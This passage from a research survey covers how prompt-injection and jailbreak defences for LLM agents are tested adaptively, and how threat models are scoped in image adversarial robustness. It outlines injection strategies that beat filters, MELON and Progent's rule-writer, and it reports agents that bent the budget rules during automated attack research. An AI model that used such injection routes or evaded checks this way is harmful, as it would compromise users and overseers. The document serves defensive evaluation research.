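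Agents also looked for ways around the rules. Late in one run, Opus 4.6 made the string longer than allowed, searched for lucky random starting values, and started new attacks from strings it had already optimised. These tricks lowered the loss on the request used for development but did not help on other requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that the string could contain the words the model was supposed to produce. The researchers accepted this as valid, but told the agent to stop because it wasn't a new attack method. Anyone testing a defence with an agent therefore needs a separate check that its attacks stay within the budget.

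*Claudini* recommends attacks developed by agents as the minimum test for any new defence. The case for this is good when the defence resembles the two in the paper's experiments. Both were single models with available gradients, and the researchers had already chosen the loss. The agents chose and revised the optimiser, but they did not have to read an unfamiliar defence and find a loss that reflects how it makes its decision. That was the main difficulty with *The Odds are Odd* and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had to do more of this work and succeeded much less often, though they were also based on older models.

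### How much of the work agents can do

Other experiments suggest that agents do better when they can change more of the attack. In *AutoRISE* (2026), which generates jailbreaks, an agent that could rewrite the whole attack program did best, followed by one that chose from a library of strategies and then one that could only adjust settings. The comparison used only GPT-4.1 as a target, so the advantage might be larger or smaller against a better-defended model.

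*AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve prompt injections over several rounds. The researchers compared it with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of tries against the target. The table shows the success rates against agents with different defences:

| Defence | *AutoDojo* | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 23.1% |
| DataFilter | 33.4% | 5.7% |
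| PIGuard | 28.0% | 18.1% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 5.1% |

The four earlier attacks were all adaptive, but testing DataFilter with only those four would have shown a success rate of at most 5.7%. However, one earlier attack did better than *AutoDojo* against a defence called DRIFT, and another tied with it against one called ROPE.

*APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, also tried *AutoDojo* against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *AutoDojo* was barely more successful than the original attacks in the AgentDojo test set, so the paper leaves it out of the reported adaptive tests. The paper attributes this result to the particular combination of attack and model, and says that a broader test would need other strategies. This interpretation is right, because a tool that adapts well to one system may fail to adapt to another.

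At the end of 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that experts routinely broke leading language models and defences after existing automated attacks had failed. Even so, the general claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated has become hard to support. The no-free-lunch argument holds for a fixed attack, because a designer can build a defence to stop it, but it is much weaker for an agent that can read the new defence and write a different attack.

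## Testing the defences of language models and agents

Language models have no default attack as dependable as projected gradient descent is for image classifiers. Testers use trained attacker models, search programs and people, and the results depend heavily on what information each attacker has and how long the attack continues.

### Why gradients work poorly on text

A gradient attack on an image makes small changes to pixels, but text cannot be changed by such small amounts. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so an attacker can still compute a gradient for those numbers, but it is difficult to turn the result back into text.

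Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "lock" at (1.0, 0.2) and "key" at (0.4, 0.9), and a gradient step moved from "lock" to (0.9, 0.3). No token has that embedding, and the nearest is still "lock", so the step changes nothing. A step long enough to reach "key" is too long for the gradient to predict its effect reliably, because changing one word can alter the model's answer abruptly.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change it gradually by following a gradient. GCG instead makes one replacement at a time and checks the effect on the model, which is slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, optimising a text of 20 tokens takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Agents add another obstacle because a gradient cannot pass through a tool call such as a mailbox search.

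### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses the results to change how it writes the next batch. A trained model, a search program or a person can run the loop.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the candidates, and training makes it more likely to write texts like the successful ones. The team gave their attacker model the section of each paper that explained the defence. In each session it made five attempts at a goal, with the system's reply and a score after every attempt, and there were 32 sessions for each test case. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, rates each result against the others in its group:

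$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of result $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, where a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the attacker model more likely to produce the successful texts and less likely to produce the others. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the attacker model learns nothing. A graded score, such as the probability that the target model assigns to the answer the attacker wants, helps avoid this.

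The search version doesn't change the attacker model's weights. In each round, one language model reads some earlier injections and their results, then writes eight new ones. Another rates from 1 to 10 how close each injection came to the attacker's goal. The program sorts the injections into a grid by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps the best in each cell so that one successful idea doesn't displace the rest. The team allowed up to 800 queries per case.

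Graded scores can mislead the attacker. In one experiment, an attacker model that was supposed to make the target produce a certain phrase learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the score rose, but the rise was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

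### Twelve defences in four families

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, choosing for each the version of the loop that seemed most likely to work.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Successful injections often presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to finish before it could do the user's, so reminding the agent of the user's task didn't help. The third, RPO, adds a prompt that its designers optimised to prevent harmful answers. The reinforcement-learning attack broke it in 98% of cases and a gradient attack in 96%.

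Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed in every case. So did StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. The attacks on StruQ mostly imitated messages from the system's operator. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, the model on which *Claudini* later tried its programs, was 2% for static attacks and 96% for the search.

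Four of the defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters, which are separate classifiers that screen text for attacks. The search had access to the filter's verdict and confidence score. When the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against the other three.

The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming data. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction hidden in the data. The reinforcement-learning attack got past the detector every time and made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy.

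The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on agents built on two models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
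| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so testing a defence on that model with the static attack alone would have shown perfect protection even if the defence did nothing. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the static attack.

With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor each lowered the search's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points. The team think that repeated runs would break these combinations too, but they did not test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

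The team noticed no attack strategy that was new to the literature. The attacks worked because the loop fitted familiar tricks to each defence.

### What knowledge of MELON added

MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the data the agent has read. If both runs lead to the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to an instruction in the data rather than to the user.

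On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded against MELON in 23% of cases. The search succeeded in 76% with no information about how MELON worked, because it happened to find injections that triggered the tool call only in the run with the user's real request. Nasr and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew MELON's paper and code. The search soon produced conditional injections that applied to the user's request but not to a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

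Searching against the defended system therefore accounted for most of the increase, and knowledge of the design added 19 points. MELON's method is public, so by Kerckhoffs' principle 95% is the figure to use. An operator could replace the summary with another harmless request and keep that request secret. This might not help much, because an injection can name the tasks it applies to instead of the one it should avoid.

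### People and automated search

The same team held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a user's task with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. They did not know whether a defence was running, but they beat every challenge. They made 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

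Most submissions failed, and some defences made success rarer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%, but a defence with a rate that low can still be broken when many people attack it.

At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven. Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario independently, while the search ran only once, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that a large group finds weaknesses that one automated run misses, but much weaker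 evidence about whether a typical expert is better than the program.

### The weaker attacker in *AutoDojo*

The attacker in *AutoDojo* has far less information. They can plant text where the agent will read it, such as in a hotel review, and count how often the text worked. But they don't know which defence is running, what the user will ask, or why an attempt failed.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, reads a ranked list of earlier injections, suggests what kind of defence might be stopping them, and writes a new injection. It gets six rounds. Several user requests lead the agent to the same planted text, and injections that work for more of them rank higher. This gives the search a graded score even though each attempt either succeeds or fails.

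The researchers tested ten defences. The table gives success rates against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
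| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one because the researchers required it to produce a new text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

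PIGuard's perfect score against the static attack depended on how that attack was worded. The filter checks each sentence and removes those that look like injected instructions. In one banking case, the static injection was an obvious command inside a bill, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The adaptive version presented the attacker's account as ordinary payment details, so none of its sentences looked like a command. PIGuard let the bill through, and the agent paid the attacker. In the banking tasks, the adaptive attack raised PIGuard's failure rate from zero to 56.3%.

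GPT-4o-mini is an old model and was the most vulnerable of the five in the main tests. With PIGuard on the other four, the adaptive attack succeeded in 0.8% to 10.5% of cases. Nasr and colleagues measured their 71% on a different set of tasks with a much stronger attacker, so the two results are compatible.

The risk also depends on how much users leave to the agent. Some requests specify the action and every detail, while others ask the agent to do whatever is on an online to-do list. With PIGuard, the attack succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the cases that left the action open, though there were only 24 open cases. An injected task is harder to distinguish from a legitimate one when the agent is supposed to take its tasks from a web page.

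Knowledge of the MELON defence had revealed a specific loophole, but extra information about PIGuard made the attack less successful. When the researchers gave the attacking language model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that no longer worked on the agent.

### Rules enforced outside the model

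The defences that held up best in *AutoDojo* restrict what the agent can do. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, and an ordinary program checks every call against the list. If the user asks for a summary of today's appointments, the list might allow the agent to read the calendar but not to send email. The program would then block an email even if an injection caused the agent to try to send one.

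To beat a classifier-based filter, an attacker has to find wording that passes it and still persuades the agent. But rewording can't get a forbidden call past a fixed rule, so the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted calls or change the rules.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers hide database commands in data such as web form entries. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's data, not by getting better at detecting malicious entries. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

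Progent has a weak point because a language model writes its rules and can update them as the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues built an attack on this part. Their injection described the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already approved, in the hope that the model would add it to the list. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran everything three times. The average success rates were:

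| Application | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks can't show whether Progent works, because the attacks failed there even without it. In the other two applications, Progent clearly helped, and the adaptive attack did worse overall than the static one. The researchers think the polite wording aimed at the rule-writing model made the injection less convincing to the agent, much as PIGuard's scores had misdirected the *AutoDojo* search. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence. The test used only eight user tasks per application, and the researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

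In *AutoDojo*, Progent also remained effective on the four other models, where the adaptive attack succeeded in 0.5% to 4.6% of cases. On three of them, it succeeded slightly more often than the static attack. But the search for attacks was run against a copy of Progent whose rules came from a different language model, so an attacker who could test attacks on the real system might do better.

Strict rules can also stop the agent from doing its job. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, which blocks a sensitive call if its details come from untrusted text, the agents completed 43.3% and 25.0% of the tasks, and attack success was below 3%. ROPE comes largely from the team behind *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be useful.

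CaMeL goes further by having one language model write a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. A second model reads the data but cannot call tools. Nasr and colleagues did not test such defences because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They suggest testing these defences on tasks where the agent's next step should depend on what it reads, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one.

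Several other attacks remain largely untried:

- The attacker could pursue a goal that needs only permitted calls. If the user has asked the agent to pay a bill, a rule that allows payments may not stop one to the wrong account.
- Some systems ask the user to approve risky actions, and an injection could make a harmful action look routine. Frequent requests also teach users to approve without reading.
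- Information can leak indirectly. CaMeL's designers showed, for example, that an attacker could learn something by making the program fail at a chosen point.

Rules on tool calls also don't cover harm done through text alone, such as a false summary that the user then acts on.

No study described here has combined a capable agent, an attacker who knows the rules, and a long search for permitted routes to the goal. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, comes close for DRIFT, a defence that limits the agent to a planned series of tool calls. The paper used AI coding assistants to read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT and then write attacks, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. However, DRIFT also relies on a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to fool that model.

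### GPT-Red

Attacker models built for testing can also supply training data. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learned at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Each training scenario had its own threat model, which specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as an email or part of a file, and what counted as success.

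By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of a public contest. Gray Swan, which organised the contest, reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in the original, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

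This is the opposite of what Nasr and colleagues found a year earlier, when people beat the automated search. GPT-Red had much more training than that search, on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. The scenarios and target models also differed, and OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made. The result still makes it hard to argue that people are always the stronger attackers.

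GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item on the real machine to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order.

After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, a term that usually means injections in the user's own message. The test used scenarios kept out of training, so it shows that the model's resistance extends to new situations. It did not test the model against a different attacker.

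### Why more attacks can train a weaker defence

A model can learn to resist one attacker's habits without becoming much safer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, studied this with two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacked two small language models on the same 560 pairs of tasks, and the researchers saved every successful injection:

| Target model | Attacker | Task pairs broken | Injections saved |
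|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 |

They then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Imitation taught the model to act as it had when there was no injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing the user's task without doing the attacker's. Finally, the researchers tried three attacks that had played no part in the training, one static and two adaptive, on 40 new pairs of tasks. The table shows how many pairs the most successful of the three attacks broke:

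| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith supplied more attacks for both models, but the defence trained on its attacks was weaker in three of the four comparisons. Only the first difference is large; the others amount to one or two cases and could easily be chance. The experiment shows that a larger collection of attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but it is weak evidence that larger collections usually make defences worse.

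After imitation training, Llama also completed only 15% to 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. This drop may itself account for some of its resistance.

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept reusing the same tricks. An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by looking for another trick once it has found one that works. Both attackers also had incentives for variety, but these were based on differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had found that their attacker could score well on such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick.

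To check this, the team used a language model to describe how each injection worked, and a statistical method to reduce the descriptions to a short list of strategies. Another language model then scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained injections from one of the unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early in training, so thousands of additional successes added little that would help a defender recognise the new attack.

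PIPETTE, the team's own system, pays its attacker an extra reward for unfamiliar strategies:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-E)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is how well the strategies already on the list explain the attack. A successful attack with an $E$ of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, one with an $E$ of 0.2 gets 0.8, and a failed attack gets nothing, however original it is. The list grows during training, so the reward for repeating a new trick soon disappears. On Qwen3-4B, this attacker's strategies reached a score of about 0.60 on the unseen attack.

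Google also rewards novel techniques when it generates attacks on Gemini 4. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that the company has not published how it divides attacks into strategies or how many strategies its tests cover. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a large number of attacks uses many strategies or only a few.

### Robustness to a new attacker

Training a model on a fixed set of attacks protects it poorly against others. MetaSecAlign was trained this way, and the success rate of attacks against it rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks were adaptive. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where adversarial training has worked only when new attacks are computed during training, and only against the kind of attack used. GPT-Red's self-play also generates new attacks during training, but for text.

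OpenAI offers some evidence of wider robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 97% of the attacks in several tests of injections planted in web pages and developer tools. On the company's hardest test of direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. OpenAI reports that the success rate of this attack fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a rate near 10% would be far above the 0.05% average for GPT-Red's direct injections, and an outside attacker would choose the attack that works best.

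PIPETTE is a more direct test because its designers kept the final attacks out of training. The two adaptive attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases across three models, and the agents remained about as useful as before. In the team's earlier work, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, six adaptive attacks had average success rates of 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. That defence trains the agent to check whether its next action serves the user's request, which it can still do when the wording of an attack is new.

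These results suggest that varied training helps against some new attackers. But the designers of the defences ran the tests themselves, and the new attackers were automated programs. A person or a coding agent that studied the trained model for weeks might find a strategy that the collection doesn't include.

Public challenges bring in new attackers, though not necessarily skilled ones. Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection, discusses one in which 6,000 attempts to compromise an AI assistant failed. Willison accepts that training has made such attacks much harder, but advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

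## Attacks outside the defence's stated threat model

A successful attack does not refute a defence's claim if it relies on something that the claim excludes.

### The scope rule

Carlini and colleagues say that a paper attacking a published defence should keep to the defence's stated threat model. In their example, a defence is claimed to withstand changes to a picture with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.5, and a critic fools it with changes whose $\ell_\infty$ norm is below 0.1. They consider this important and useful research, because it shows that the defence may be of limited use in practice. But it is not a break, because the designers never claimed to stop that type of attack.

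Both norms measure the size of a change. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, then

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the total change. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The table shows three ways to change one:

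| Change | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Within the claimed $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.4 | No |
| 225 pixels by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 22.5 | Yes |
| One pixel by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, nearly twice the limit. Turning one pixel from black to white stays within that limit, even though it is ten times the critic's largest change to any pixel. Neither limit is stricter than the other, because each allows changes that the other forbids.

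The middle row shows why a critic should measure every successful picture by the defence's own standard. An attack designed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm may happen to produce a picture with only 225 changed pixels. That picture is within the defence's claim, so it breaks the defence regardless of which attack produced it.

An attacker may also use less than the threat model allows. *Breaking the Assumptions*, a 2026 audit of jailbreak defences, uses publicly available prompts and an attacker who doesn't know which defence is running. The paper justifies this by arguing that a defence that fails against off-the-shelf attacks cannot be claimed to withstand adaptive ones. This is right, because even a weak attack breaks a defence if it succeeds within the threat model.

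### Other measures of distance

The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues is the best-known case of a defence that resisted attacks within its stated limit but not attacks beyond it. They trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and invited other researchers to attack it under that limit. The best published attack in 2018 succeeded on 10.4% of digits.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the defence's limit on how much any one pixel could change. Their attack keeps the total change small, so it tends to alter a few pixels a lot. They computed pictures that fooled three undefended networks, then tested those pictures on the defended one. At one setting, 99.6% of the pictures fooled it, and the largest pixel change in each picture averaged 0.999, more than three times the limit.

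They argued that the pictures still looked almost unaltered, and so the $\ell_\infty$ norm is a poor measure of what people notice. However, the pictures they printed to show this came from a weaker attack setting, which succeeded 39.9% of the time. At the setting that succeeded 99.6% of the time, the total change was three times as large. The experiment shows that some barely visible changes beat the classifier, but not that they do so nearly every time.

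Sharma and Chen also tried to train the classifier for larger perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.4, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from about 98% to 11%, roughly what guessing would achieve, so the designers could not have claimed robustness to larger perturbations simply by training for them.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the same classifier by freely changing every part of the picture except the digit and the pixels next to it. A person could still read the digit, but the classifier's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, and it took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. Raising the budget further could not have solved this problem, because a budget big enough to allow the background changes would also allow the attacker to replace the digit with another one.

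In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained an image generator to draw a requested digit without starting from an existing picture, then searched its outputs for drawings that the classifier misclassified. Five people looked at each drawing, and it counted as a success if a majority saw the requested digit. Against the classifier of Mądry and colleagues, 85.2% of the drawings were successes. An undefended network of the same design classified 95.1% of the successful drawings correctly, so they were not just hard to read.

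Song and colleagues also attacked a defence with a mathematical proof that, for 94.2% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the answer. People recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of the drawings that fooled this defence. The proof is still correct, and Song and colleagues state that their result does not mean the defence is broken, because they were considering a different threat model.

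The two percentages also measure different things. At most 5.8% of the test digits are vulnerable to an attack within the limit. The 88.8% is a share of drawings that had already fooled the classifier, so it could be just as high even if such drawings were rare and hard to find.

### Defending against several measures at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness under several measures at once is impossible in some cases, so designers cannot always respond to such results by claiming it.

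In their example, a classifier has to decide whether a label is +1 or −1. It gets one strong clue, which usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak clues, which are very noisy and average only 0.02 times the label. One attacker may change every clue by up to 0.04. This is too little to disguise the strong clue, but if the label is +1, it can move the average of the weak clues from 0.02 to −0.02, so that they point to the wrong label. Another attacker may make changes that total 2 across all the clues. That is enough to flip the strong clue from −1 to +1, but shifting every weak clue by 0.04 would take a total of 400.

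Suppose the strong clue points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The true label may be +1, with the weak clues altered, or −1, with the strong clue flipped. Both cases produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Averaged over the two attacks, the classifier's error rate is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh also found a trade-off on real pictures, though a less extreme one. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes for each picture. Training against both raised the second figure to 61.1%. Without a trade-off, it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy that a model trained only against $\ell_1$ changes kept against those changes alone.

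A claim to resist two kinds of change is incomplete if it does not say whether the attacker may combine them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier against small pixel changes and small rotations. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Attacks outside the threat model need as much care as attacks inside it. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier against $\ell_\infty$ changes, its first layer learned to ignore any pixel darker than a certain threshold. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the threshold masks the gradient needed to find those changes. The classifier therefore appeared robust to gradient-based $\ell_2$ attacks, until gradient-free attacks helped to reduce its accuracy to 11.3%.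 A tester who had tried only projected gradient descent might have concluded that the defence also worked against $\ell_2$ attacks, which it did not claim to stop.

### Unforeseen attacks

Designers cannot list every kind of change an attacker might make. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one who can do everything the defence prepared for and something more. If $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of picture $x$ that the designers planned for and $T(x)$ is the larger set available to the attacker, then

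$$\max_{x'\in T(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

because the attacker can still pick anything in $S(x)$. Some loss of accuracy under $T$ is therefore compatible with the original claim. The practical question is how much of the robustness carries over.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured this with six attacks that most defences had never met. One limits the total change to the pixels. The others warp the picture, alter its JPEG encoding, or cover it with fog, snow or a striped pattern, and the attacker adjusts each of these to do the most damage. For each attack $A$, a model $M$ gets a score based on its accuracy at six sizes of change:

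$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

The ATA in the denominator is the best accuracy that training against the same attack can achieve at that size. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as models that specialise in the attack. The table gives results for models that the team trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes with different budgets:

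| Training budget | Ordinary accuracy | Score on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carries over, since every adversarially trained model beats the one without adversarial training on the unforeseen attacks. But raising the training budget from 8 to 16 improves the $\ell_\infty$ score and lowers the score on unforeseen attacks. Someone who ranked the models only on the attack used in training would pick the one with a budget of 16, although the model with a budget of 4 does better on unforeseen attacks and ordinary images. Training against $\ell_2$ changes gave a higher mean score on the unforeseen attacks, 50.7 at best.

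Kang and colleagues advise against training on the six attacks before testing with them, because the attacks would then no longer be unforeseen. They also found that the size of the change matters. One model trained against $\ell_2$ changes seemed to cope well with warped pictures, but only when the warping was slight.

### Testing against the wrong goal

With language models, testers can easily confuse defences against jailbreaks with defences against prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, explain that the categories overlap because jailbreaks are defined by their goal, getting content that the model's safety training forbids, and injections by their method, overriding instructions that the model should trust. They count messages typed by the user as injections too, if they override the application's instructions. Getting a translation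 tool to write computer code is therefore an injection, though it breaks no safety rule. A harmful request sent to a model with no other instructions can be a jailbreak but not an injection, because it has no instructions to override.

*BASIS* (2026) defends against injections. It assumes that the developer writes the instructions and that the attacker can put any text into a separate data field but cannot change the instructions. Suppose a tester types a jailbreak in place of the instructions and the model explains how to make a weapon. The model has followed the instructions rather than the data, as an injection defence intends, so the fault is in the model's safety training, not in *BASIS*.

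The opposite mismatch arises with *DoubtProbe* (2026), a jailbreak defence whose threat model explicitly excludes injections through retrieved documents and tools. A web page might contain an instruction for an agent to forward an invoice to a stranger. Forwarding an invoice is usually harmless, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests is unlikely to flag it.

A mismatched test can also make an injection defence look good, because the model may refuse most jailbreaks even with the defence switched off.

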